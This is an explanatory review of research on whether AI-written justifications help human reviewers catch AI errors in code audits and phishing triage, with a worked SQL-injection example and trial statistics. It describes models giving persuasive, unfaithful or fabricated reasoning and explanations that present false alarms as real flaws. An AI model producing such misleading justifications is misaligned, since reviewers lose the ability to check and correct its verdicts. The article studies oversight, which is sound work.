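# Do AI-written justifications help or mislead human reviewers in security audits?

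## What the reviewer is shown, and how to tell whether a justification helps

A security audit is a systematic search of software for flaws that an attacker could use. Auditors have long combined their own reading of the code with static analysis tools, which use rules to find flaws without running the code. Large language models now help with both. They report flaws, dismiss warnings from older tools and sort incoming alerts, usually with a few sentences of reasons for each answer. A person then decides what to fix, often with little other information. The reasons may help that person notice that the AI is wrong, or they may make its mistakes easier to accept. AI safety researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, the wider problem of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot fully check unaided.

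The bottleneck in security work is now working out which potential flaws are real, rather than finding them, according to *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), written in June by a former leader of the Go programming language's security team. By mid-November 2026, the bodies that number publicly known flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the figure, believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November and that of the tracking site CVE.ICU as 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

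### One warning, from detection to decision

Take an invented example. An online shop lets customers look up an order by its reference number, and its code contains these two lines:

```
42   query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ref = '" + ref + "'"
43   rows = db.run(query)
```

The program builds a database command by pasting the customer's text, `ref`, between two quotation marks. A customer who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation marks early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every order in the shop. Security engineers call this SQL injection because the command is written in SQL.

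An AI system reads the file and marks line 42 "unsafe". That one-word answer is the verdict. The justification is the text the model writes below the verdict to support it: "The value of ref comes from the web request and reaches the query on line 42 without any check. An attacker can read other customers' orders." The claim that line 42 is unsafe is a finding, whether a language model or an older tool makes it.

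The reviewer can agree and order a fix, or disagree and close the warning. Before choosing, she can read the code between the web request and the query, or type the hostile text into a test copy of the shop. If other customers' orders appear, she has a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration that triggers the flaw. She probably has a queue of such warnings. Deciding which are real and which to handle first is called triage.

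Suppose line 31 calls a helper function in another file, and the helper rejects anything but digits. Then the hostile text never reaches the database, and the verdict is a false alarm. The opposite mistake is a false all-clear, where the AI calls unsafe code safe, for example because it found the helper but missed a second page of the shop that doesn't call it.

A reviewer who rewrites line 42 because of the false alarm makes a commission error, acting on an aid's wrong advice. If she leaves a flawed file unopened because the AI flagged nothing in it, she makes an omission error. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists know this bias best from studies of pilots.

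### Convincing, accurate and faithful

A justification is convincing if it makes the reader more inclined to believe the verdict, accurate if what it states about the code is true, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached the verdict. A justification can easily have one of these properties without the others. The justification for line 42 is convincing because it names a variable, a line and a consequence, but the words "without any check" are false. If the model had left those words out, every remaining statement about the code's data flow could have been true, and the reader would still have drawn the wrong conclusion because the text would not have mentioned the helper.

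Faithfulness is harder to judge. The model may have flagged line 42 because it resembles textbook examples of SQL injection and composed the account of the web request afterwards, though that account could still be correct. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often reached correct verdicts about vulnerabilities while giving fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. Accuracy matters most for a decision about one warning, and the reviewer can test it against the code. Faithfulness, which she cannot test that way, matters more when she uses one good justification to predict whether the same model will be right about the next file.

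Readers' approval of a justification is a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. When an answer was wrong, the odds that they accepted it were 1.7 times as high with an explanation that only supported the answer as with one that argued for and against it. Yet they rated the one-sided explanation more helpful. Oversight researchers call two related set-ups consultancy, where one AI argues for one answer to a judge, and debate, where two AIs argue for opposite answers.

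It also helps to keep the justification separate from the evidence. Engineers who certify software do this routinely. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* distinguishes the claim about a system, the objective evidence, and the argument that links the evidence to the claim. An AI's justification is an argument, while the code and the result of running the hostile input are evidence. Text that only looks like a demonstration is not evidence. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of published proofs of concept, in which AI-written fakes have become common for prominent flaws. The team's most frequent reason for rejecting a code repository, though, is that it contains no exploit code.

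### Cheaper checking or added persuasion

There are two rival accounts of what a justification does to the person reading it.

The hypothesis that explanations help by making answers easier to check comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat the reviewer as someone who weighs effort against reward. She can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it, which takes almost no effort but risks error. An explanation reduces blind acceptance only if it makes verification much easier. Explanations that take as long to check as the task itself should change little, which the researchers think accounts for many earlier null results. Their own experiments, with people solving mazes, fit the prediction. In the shop example, "without any check" points the reviewer to the code between the request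 and line 42. If she follows the call on line 31, she can see within a few minutes that the alarm is false.

On the persuasion hypothesis, a justification makes the reviewer more likely to believe the verdict, even if the justification is poor. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe this view, in which the mere presence of an explanation may raise trust or anchor people to the AI's answer. The reviewer sees a line number and a plausible attack, concludes that the model's analysis was thorough, and orders the fix.

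If justifications make the AI's verdict easier to check, reviewers should accept it more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong. If justifications work by persuading reviewers, they should accept the verdict more often whether or not it is right.

Experiments outside security have found both patterns. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Adding AI-written explanations to the AI's answers raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from incorrect ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. This is what we would expect if explanations made answers easier to check, although people still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found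 instead that persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Participants also took longer to decide, but did not get better at detecting errors.

### Why average accuracy hides the answer

The obvious way to test a justification is to count how many decisions people get right with and without it. That count mixes two different changes. Each decision falls into one of four cells:

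| | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct decision | Underreliance: a right verdict rejected |
| **AI wrong** | Wrong verdict accepted | AI's error caught |

Vasconcelos and colleagues call every case in the lower left cell overreliance. A stricter definition counts only people who do worse than they would have done alone because they followed the AI when it was wrong. Showing this requires a comparison group without AI, which many experiments lack. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that describes what one wants from a reviewer, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

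How often people follow the AI does not measure how well they tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives three verdicts, two of them right, and a reviewer follows two and rejects one. If she rejects the wrong one, all three of her decisions are correct, but if she rejects a right one, only one is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses these proportions to show that the same rate of following can produce a final accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

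Final accuracy can also be a misleading measure of whether a justification helps. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, mostly because the second group agreed with the AI more often. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Agreeing more raised accuracy because the AI was usually right, and someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%.

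That comparison changed two things at once. Averaged over both kinds of display, the written explanations alone improved accuracy by raising acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. There was no sign that they helped people spot errors, since the share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

A short formula separates the parts. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Let the gain be the rise in the share of right verdicts that reviewers accept once they see the justification, and the loss the rise in the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. The change in the share of correct decisions is then

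**net effect = *a* × gain when the AI is right − (1 − *a*) × loss when it is wrong**

For the two groups of car buyers, the gain is 9.6 points and the loss is 8.4. The net effect is therefore 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points, which equals the difference in accuracy. If a justification makes checking easier, as on the LSAT questions, the loss is negative and the net effect is positive however accurate the AI is, but if it only persuades, the net effect depends on *a*.

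In an invented example for the online shop, reviewers accept 70% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones when they see the verdicts alone, and 85% and 65% when they also see justifications. The justifications therefore produce a gain of 15 points on right verdicts and a loss of 25 points on wrong ones. The net effect is zero at the break-even accuracy, where *a* equals loss ÷ (gain + loss), here 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the justifications raise the share of correct decisions by 11 points. If it is right half the time, they lower it by 5. Reviewers accept right and wrong verdicts at the same rates in both cases, so much of an experiment's headline result depends on how often the experimenter makes the AI err.

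Mistakes in security are rarely equally serious, though the calculation so far has treated them that way. Suppose leaving a real flaw in place is ten times as bad as fixing harmless code, and let *a* now stand for the accuracy of one kind of verdict at a time. Accepting a correct "unsafe" verdict prevents a missed flaw, while accepting a wrong one only wastes a little work. The gain therefore counts tenfold, and the break-even accuracy falls to 25 ÷ (150 + 25), about 14%. Accepting a wrong "safe" verdict leaves a flaw in place, so for these verdicts the loss counts tenfold instead. The break-even accuracy rises to 250 ÷ (15 + 250), about 94%.

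So a persuasive justification can do harm even when it accompanies all-clears that are right 90% of the time. Per hundred such verdicts, reviewers accept 13.5 more of the right ones, which avoids 13.5 needless fixes. They also accept 2.5 more of the wrong ones, which does as much harm as 25 needless fixes. The shop ends up worse off even though accuracy rises by 11 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for such differences by scoring decisions by expected payoff. It also distinguishes between losses due to following the AI too often or too rarely and losses due to failing to tell one case from another.

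### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The verdict that the shop is safe, which does more harm when wrong, is also harder to check. A reviewer can confirm a flaw with one input, by typing the hostile text and seeing strangers' orders appear. But no input can show that the shop is safe, because after a thousand harmless searches the next one could still expose a flaw, and a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong one. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure.

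Formal proof is a partial solution. It can rule out a specified kind of failure, but as Herley explains, it starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If an attacker can do something the proof assumed impossible, a successful attack reveals the mistake.

Justifications of equal length can therefore take the reviewer very different amounts of work to check. She can test "ref reaches the query without any check" by looking for a check, and finding one that works on every route to the query refutes the claim. To test "ref is always checked before it reaches the query", she has to consider every route through the program, including the second page that skips the helper. If the AI cites a particular line as the check, she can at least start by reading that line, but with only a broad assurance she doesn't know where to start.

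Liu and Gao found that false assurances mislead AI auditors more than false alarms do. They gave language models C and C++ functions with notes in the style of a static analysis tool, some of them fabricated. False assurances that a missing check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for some models, because the model looked for the check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% and 76% respectively, so most of the difference came from whether it checked the claim. The study tested only language models, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers accept an AI's reassurances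 as readily.

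## Security analysts sorting phishing reports with an AI's verdict and reasons

Analysts do accept an AI's verdict when it wrongly calls something safe, at least when they sort suspicious emails. The main evidence is a randomized trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. Many companies ask employees to report phishing, which is email that tricks the reader into giving away a password or opening harmful software. The reports go to a security operations center, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Most of the reported emails are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to label each one malicious or not malicious, and adds a paragraph of reasons.

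### How the trial worked

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each sort a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Chance decided which of three groups an analyst joined:

- The Control group (52 people) worked through the emails in random order, without AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on screen with each email and could open a text file containing its reasons. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
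- The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts or reasons, and didn't know that an AI had arranged the queue.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues, so Bono created some for the trial. To make a false all-clear, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached the agent's reasons for a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the reasons for a real one. Bono made false alarms the same way. Each queue contained one planted error of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 safe emails with correct verdicts.

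Bono told the Aware group that the agent was correct in about 80% of its malicious verdicts and about 95% of its safe verdicts. These rates matched the queue exactly (four out of five and 19 out of 20). Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a safe one, and their pay depended on their points and speed.

The paper gives two examples of the agent's reasons. For a malicious verdict, the agent described a fake DocuSign notification whose link led to an illegitimate domain. An analyst can confirm this by looking at the link. For an all-clear, the agent reported "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware" and said the sender and branding fitted a professional newsletter. This gives the analyst much less to check because it is a claim that something is absent.

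### Higher output, mostly from a shorter queue

With the agent's help, the analysts' F1 score on the original emails rose 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 averages precision (the share of emails the analyst labels malicious that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails the analyst catches). Analysts also found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

Both figures assume that the agent closes the emails it considers safe and that analysts see only the rest, which is how the product works. Bono calculated them by combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. Because the agent had raised no false alarms on the original emails, the analysts had none to confirm, and precision rose from 42% to 100%. Based on a comparison with the Blind group, about 83% of the gain in speed came from the shorter queue, and the other 17% came from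 what only the Aware group knew (the verdicts, the reasons and the agent's track record). The reasons alone contributed an unknown part of that 17%.

The perfect record on these emails probably overstates the agent's accuracy. Only 11 of the 93 were malicious, and an agent that misses as many as 24% of attacks could catch all 11 by chance. Bono reports that in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the agent's precision and recall were both close to 80%. With an agent at that level of accuracy, analysts still found about five times as many malicious emails per minute and F1 rose by 48%, but the F1 gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Recall was 70% with the agent and 79% without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = .497).

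### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The Aware group reviewed the whole queue, including the all-clear verdicts that the product hides, so the trial shows how people respond to them. The table gives the share of analysts whose answer matched the agent's verdict. Control analysts saw no verdict, so their column shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference in points |
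|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 (p = .367) |
| Malicious, wrong (planted false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 6 (p = .568) |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 (p = .009) |
| Not malicious, wrong (planted false all-clear) | 46% | 17% | 29 (p = .001) |

Analysts over-relied on the agent in the strict sense. They let through 46% of malicious emails when shown a false all-clear attributed to the agent, compared with 17% of the same emails when working alone.

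The Aware group also agreed more often with the agent when it correctly cleared an email, which fits the persuasion hypothesis. Among emails the agent cleared, Control analysts called safe emails safe 65% of the time and malicious emails safe 17% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. For the Aware group, the difference was 40 points. The agent made analysts more willing to call an email safe, but no better at telling safe emails from malicious ones.

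The trial can't show how much of this effect came from the written reasons, because no group saw verdicts alone and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the text file. Some may have relied only on the one-line verdict and the statement that all-clears were 95% correct. The planted reasons were also unusual, because Bono made sure that no detail in them obviously conflicted with the email. When the agent makes a real mistake, its reasons might misdescribe a link, which a careful reader could notice. Or they might fit the email better than borrowed text does and mislead more people.

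### Whether analysts rubber-stamped the verdicts

According to the paper's abstract, analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The discussion section extends this claim to the agent's verdicts in general, which is hard to reconcile with the false all-clears. Even for malicious verdicts, Bono's evidence is thin: the Aware group was not significantly more likely than the Control group to accept them, and it spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

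The result on wrong malicious verdicts rests on five planted false alarms, of which each analyst saw one. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 13 points fewer acceptances to 25 points more, so the agent could have had a large effect that the trial was too small to detect. The trial also does not firmly establish that false all-clears mislead analysts more than false alarms do, because the two effects differ by 23 points, with a margin of error of roughly 25.

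The cause of the extra time is unclear because the Aware and Control groups also saw the emails in different orders. In the Aware group, four of the five malicious emails were among the first five, when people may work slowly because the task is new. In the Control group, they could appear anywhere. Comparing the Aware group with the Blind group, which had the same order, could have settled the question, but the paper's tables on behavior compare the Aware group only with the Control group. The difference in order also leaves some doubt about the cause of the false all-clears, since an analyst who sees several attacks early and then almost none might relax, with or without an AI's verdict.

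Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The paper still reports the 29-point increase in misses, and presents it as an argument for the product's design.

### What an accepted false all-clear costs

The agent cleared 20 emails in each queue, 19 of them correctly. With the agent's verdict and reasons, the average analyst gets 19 × 0.21 = 4.0 more of the safe emails right and catches 0.29 fewer malicious ones. By the net-effect formula, accuracy on these emails rises by 18.5 points. But 4.0 ÷ 0.29 is about 14, so the help does more harm than good if missing an attack is more than about 14 times as bad as treating a safe email as malicious. The uncertainty in the 29-point drop in catching malicious emails is enough by itself to move that break-even ratio anywhere from about 9 to 32.

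Bono's answer is to stop showing analysts the all-clears. Since they mostly agree with the agent anyway, the argument goes, their review adds little and takes time. But the aided analysts still caught 54% of the false all-clears, and if the agent closes those emails itself, nobody catches any. The trial's figures allow a comparison of all three arrangements for the 20 cleared emails, leaving aside the cost of the analyst's time:

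| Who decides | Attacks missed (of 1) | Safe emails called malicious (of 19) | Cheapest if one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 1.00 | 0 | less than about 5 false alarms |
| An analyst who sees the verdict and reasons | 0.46 | 2.7 | about 5 to 14 false alarms |
| An analyst without AI | 0.17 | 6.7 | more than about 14 false alarms |

The trial's scoring valued one malicious email the same as four safe ones, a ratio that falls in the first row. An analyst who accepted all 20 of the agent's all-clears without reading them would have earned 19 of the 23 points available on them. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 and the Control group 15.7. Deferring to the agent was therefore a sensible way to earn money in this experiment, especially since speed also counted. Analysts might defer less where missing a malicious email has worse consequences.

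A realistic cost ratio is hard to establish. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulate alert sorting with an assumed ratio of ten to one, which would favor the middle row, but they don't derive it from actual losses. The thresholds also depend on how common attacks are. About 12% of the emails in Bono's original sample were malicious, compared with 20% of each queue. At 12%, with the agent's recall and precision still at 80%, the thresholds would rise to about 9 and 26 false alarms.

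Microsoft has kept the design and now calls the product the Security Alert Triage Agent. A preview version also handles some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. The agent resolves the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. It still writes an explanation for every alert, but an analyst has to open a resolved case to read why the agent closed it. In its documentation for the phishing version, Microsoft says that the explanations help analysts "build trust in the agent's output" and spend their time on decisions instead of repeating manual steps. But those manual steps would reveal the mistake when the agent is wrong.

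The agent's miss rate matters much more if nobody reviews the alerts it clears, and it can vary widely with the system's design. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a redesign cut the share of attacks an AI missed from 40.4% to 3.1%, with the same alerts, model and access to evidence. The new system has to state its conclusion explicitly, a separate review examines that conclusion without sharing the first analysis's context, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence. In the older designs, most missed attacks coincided with a failure to retrieve enough evidence. When a model reviewed its work within the same context, it sometimes introduced new errors. The researchers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

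### What security operations staff say about overreliance

People who work in security operations centers worry about the same kind of error. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. When asked to rate five risks of using language models, practitioners in almost all the interviews gave overreliance the highest rating, mainly because it could let attacks through. A security chief at a large international company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," with "ghosts" meaning the false alarms that have long taken up analysts' time.

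The interviewees mostly blamed human factors such as inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager said that when a tool works well, people skip a review because it is easier, then skip it again, until the model is gradually making the decisions without anyone having noticed. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. Bono's trial could not have captured this kind of drift because it lasted a single session and the tool was new to the analysts.

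Many of the practitioners wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could check the answers. Others doubted that this would protect them. A security engineer warned that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect", and an analyst pointed out that models' citations aren't always reliable. A majority wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would produce fewer false all-clears but more work.

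These are opinions, and the interviewers may have made overreliance seem more important by putting it on the list of risks. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure while the researchers vary the model's reasoning, citations and signs of confidence. Such an experiment could separate the effect of the written reasons from the effect of the verdict, which Bono's design does not do.

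### AI-written warnings for ordinary email users

Studies of people outside security teams are larger or more varied, but they don't fill that gap either. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 non-experts judge three emails alone and three with a chat assistant running on Llama 2, a small and now old model. With the assistant, they mistook fewer legitimate emails for phishing. They also accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Everyone could question the assistant freely, so the study doesn't compare a verdict alone with a verdict plus an explanation.

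In *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) compared explanations in the warnings that end users see when they click a suspicious link. The 750 participants believed they were testing a new email program. Its inbox held two phishing emails and 12 genuine ones, and the program wrongly flagged one of the genuine emails. Experts wrote some of the explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 wrote the others. Some of the AI-written explanations named a suspicious feature, such as a strange web address, while others described what would have made the email safe.

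Few people continued to the site after a warning, and the type of explanation made little difference. When an AI-written text named a suspicious feature, people continued after 11.0% of correct warnings and 14.1% of false ones. With the other style of AI-written text, they continued after 12.0% and 10.0%. Neither difference between the styles was statistically significant. Cau and colleagues interpret the false-alarm result inconsistently. In their methods, they treat more clicks on the wrongly flagged link as better because that email was genuine, but they later recommend the second style because it led to fewer of those clicks.

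Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than a plain warning. It does offer slight evidence that the explanations were persuasive. Among people who read Llama's descriptions of suspicious features, those who trusted the warning more were less likely to continue to the genuine site that the program had flagged by mistake.

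## Programmers reading AI explanations of scanner warnings and code assertions

Code scanning lets researchers study an AI's justification separately from the verdict. In Bono's phishing trial, the same AI supplied both, and analysts saw both or neither. In code scanning, a static analysis tool produces the warning from fixed rules, and a language model can then explain it. An experimenter can therefore change the explanation while keeping the warning the same, and count how often programmers tell real flaws from false alarms. In the few studies that come close to this design, programmers liked the AI-written text and may have repaired flaws better with it, but they did not measurably improve at deciding which warnings were real.

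Earlier tools used AI both to find flaws and to explain them. *Closing the Gap* (2024) describes how 17 developers at Microsoft tried one of these tools, DeepVulGuard, on their own projects. It ran inside the code editor, using a trained model to search for flaws and GPT-4 to explain them. The developers found 18% of its alerts useful, and about half of the alerts were false because the model had missed context. The developers were positive in 35% of their comments on the explanations. One admitted to stopping after a line or two.

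Another 11% of the comments pointed out that the explanation and the suggested fix didn't match. One explanation warned against using the function `btoa` for hashing, but the fix used it. The paper suggests preventing this by giving the model its own explanation when it writes the fix. That would make the two more consistent, but it would also remove a visible sign that the model had made a mistake somewhere. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations made developers better or worse at judging the alerts.

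### A scanner that detects and a model that explains

Researchers at Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, built SAFE (Static Analysis Findings Explainer), an add-on for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA that uses a language model only to explain an existing scanner's warnings. SAFE sends each warning to the model along with some of the code, then displays the model's explanation. The researchers wanted to leave detection to the scanner because anyone can trace its warnings to a rule.

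*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a first test of a prototype with 20 students and professionals. The participants looked at screenshots of warnings about injection flaws, such as SQL injection, and decided whether each flaw was real. They saw a GPT-4 explanation for some warnings and, for others, the output of Qodana, a conventional scanner for the same editor as the prototype. This is the only part of the SAFE research that compares an AI explanation with an ordinary warning.

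The participants preferred the AI text, rating it 4.24 on average on a six-point scale, against 3.45 for Qodana, and 13 of the 20 chose it as their favorite. But their decisions were no better with it. The ten people who began with the AI text classified 52% of the warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who began with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the AI text and 24% with Qodana. Random guessing would have given about 50%. Neither difference between the tools was statistically significant.

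The gap between the two groups was much larger than the gap between the tools. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people saw the tools, but with only ten people in each group, it may reflect chance differences between the groups' members. Either way, the test was too small and noisy to detect a moderate effect of the text on accuracy.

### False alarms explained as real flaws

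The prototype's explanations followed a fixed structure, which led the model to describe nonexistent flaws for some false alarms. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) checked the next version's explanations themselves and found that even for false alarms, the text still implied that the code was vulnerable.

This is unsurprising given the prompt, which asks GPT-4o to explain "the vulnerability detected" in the code, with its cause, consequences and possible remedies, and does not invite it to disagree with the scanner. The model also received only the method containing the flagged line and, where the scanner had recorded one, the path of the data. In the online shop, it would have received line 42 without the contents of the helper, and could have described an attack that the helper makes impossible.

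Expert ratings may not reveal this kind of error. Four experienced security trainers rated the explanations from this version of SAFE and judged 90% accurate and all free of invented details. But the researchers had defined accuracy as capturing the scanner's message and the meaning of the code, and an explanation can capture the scanner's message even when that message is wrong.

Johnson and colleagues suggest telling the model to validate each warning before explaining it, or filtering out false alarms another way first. How well the first option works depends on the model. In their own benchmark, which used a public collection of Java test programs, GPT-4o found nearly every real flaw, but 41% of the programs it called vulnerable were safe, compared with 22% for GPT-5. A model that flags code this readily would confirm many of the scanner's false alarms and then explain them.

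What the model is asked to do also matters. The AI auditors that Liu and Gao tested were told to judge the code, and they often disputed false alarms, whereas SAFE's model was told to explain a flaw. Rewording the instructions may not be enough, though, because Liu and Gao found that no wording of the prompt reliably made their models more skeptical of a tool's false notes. Adding a separate step in which the model first checked each note against the code did help. When the notes were false assurances, this step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was only about half as large and could have been due to chance.

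### Explanations with links into the code

The redesigned SAFE gives the model access to the whole project. Before writing an explanation, the model must look up the scanner rule that fired, read the flagged code, and read the code at both ends of the data's path. It can search other files, but it can't change code or issue its own verdict. The explanation opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by short sections on what the flaw is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. A separate pane lists each step of the data's path, with a link to the relevant line of code.

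These links should make checking easier, and Vasconcelos and colleagues expect explanations that do this to reduce overreliance. A reviewer of the online shop could follow the links from the web request to the database command and find the call to the helper. But the template still has no section for reasons to doubt the warning, and it requires an attack scenario and a fix for every finding, including the false ones.

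To test the redesign, Johnson and colleagues had 24 people use both versions, half starting with the old one. The participants were mostly developers and students, and 14 had never used a static analysis tool. They worked on an unpublished Java program that the institute uses for training, so the models could not have memorized it. With each version, participants had 15 minutes for five warnings, some real and some false. They labeled each warning real, false or unsure and proposed a fix.

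| Measure | First version | Redesign | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | p = .011 |
| Warnings classified correctly | 46% | 53% | p = .59 |
| Correct fixes for real flaws | 19% | 41% | p = .069 |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 | p = .21 |

Both versions included AI explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than a bare warning. The versions also differed in layout, level of detail and how the model produced the text. When interviewers asked what had made the difference, participants mostly mentioned how the text was organized, such as its summary and fixed sections.

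The researchers call the accuracy result "uninformative", not evidence that the two versions work equally well. Participants recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, because a typical warning took 3.5 minutes and they had 15 minutes for five warnings. Most people therefore contributed two or three decisions per version. Even if every decision counted as independent, the 7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Accuracy differed more between the two sets of warnings (41% and 64%) than between the two versions.

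More seriously, the researchers report one accuracy figure for real flaws and false alarms combined, so an explanation that made people accept more of both could leave it unchanged. The figure therefore can't show whether the redesign stopped the model from presenting false alarms as real flaws, which was its purpose.

### Better repairs without better judgment

The improvement in fixes is the most encouraging result on performance, but it is uncertain. Two coders graded the proposed fixes without knowing who had made them or with which version. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a better-rated fix were 2.6 times as high with the redesign, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1 (no difference). The paper's abstract reports the 2.6 without the interval. The coders also graded only fixes for real flaws, since a false alarm has nothing to fix, so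 this measure leaves out cases where a programmer mistakenly proposed a fix for a false alarm.

Participants' ratings were consistent with this. They rated the redesign 0.67 points higher out of five for offering clear next steps, the largest gain on any question about the explanations. Their trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 points. Johnson and colleagues conclude that links into the code help people understand a finding more than they help people believe it. A simpler explanation may be that the trust question asked about the tool's assessment of the vulnerabilities, which came from the same scanner in both versions, so participants who understood this had no reason to answer differently.

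The interviews partly support the researchers' interpretation. Participants said that they based their trust on their own review of the code, and that the links took them to the right place faster. The usage logs are consistent with this. Of the 16 people whose use of the redesign the researchers could track, 11 jumped from a step in the data's path to the code, 106 times in total. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the developer to make the final judgment, and one warned that automatically fixing a false alarm could introduce the defect the fix was meant to remove. These themes are only illustrative, because the two coders agreed on less than half of the passages they both coded.

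At an earlier workshop with 19 practitioners, the most experienced survey respondent gave the explanations the highest trust rating, saying that one trusts the expert system behind them. Dividing the work between a scanner and a model creates a risk that readers will extend their trust in the scanner's warning to whatever the model adds, which the scanner's rules don't support.

Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, also found that AI-written reports helped programmers more with repairing flaws than with judging them. Their tool SECGen uses GPT-4o to rewrite the output of the scanner CodeQL into a structured report with a suggested patch. The SAFE redesign borrowed its sections from this report. Twenty-five programmers worked on three C programs, each with a different kind of report. With SECGen reports, they took 67% as long to write a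 correct patch as with plain CodeQL reports, but they were no better at answering questions about the flaw.

The time saving probably comes mostly from the suggested patch, which CodeQL's reports lack. Every program contained a real flaw, which CodeQL found, so nobody had to recognize a CodeQL warning as false. The third kind of report came from AmazonQ, an AI-assisted tool from Amazon that misidentified the flaw in two of the three programs. Nobody who relied on an AmazonQ report wrote a correct patch. Four novices noticed mistakes in these reports, but only after working with the other two kinds. The study had no group that worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to bad advice and how much to the difficulty of the task.

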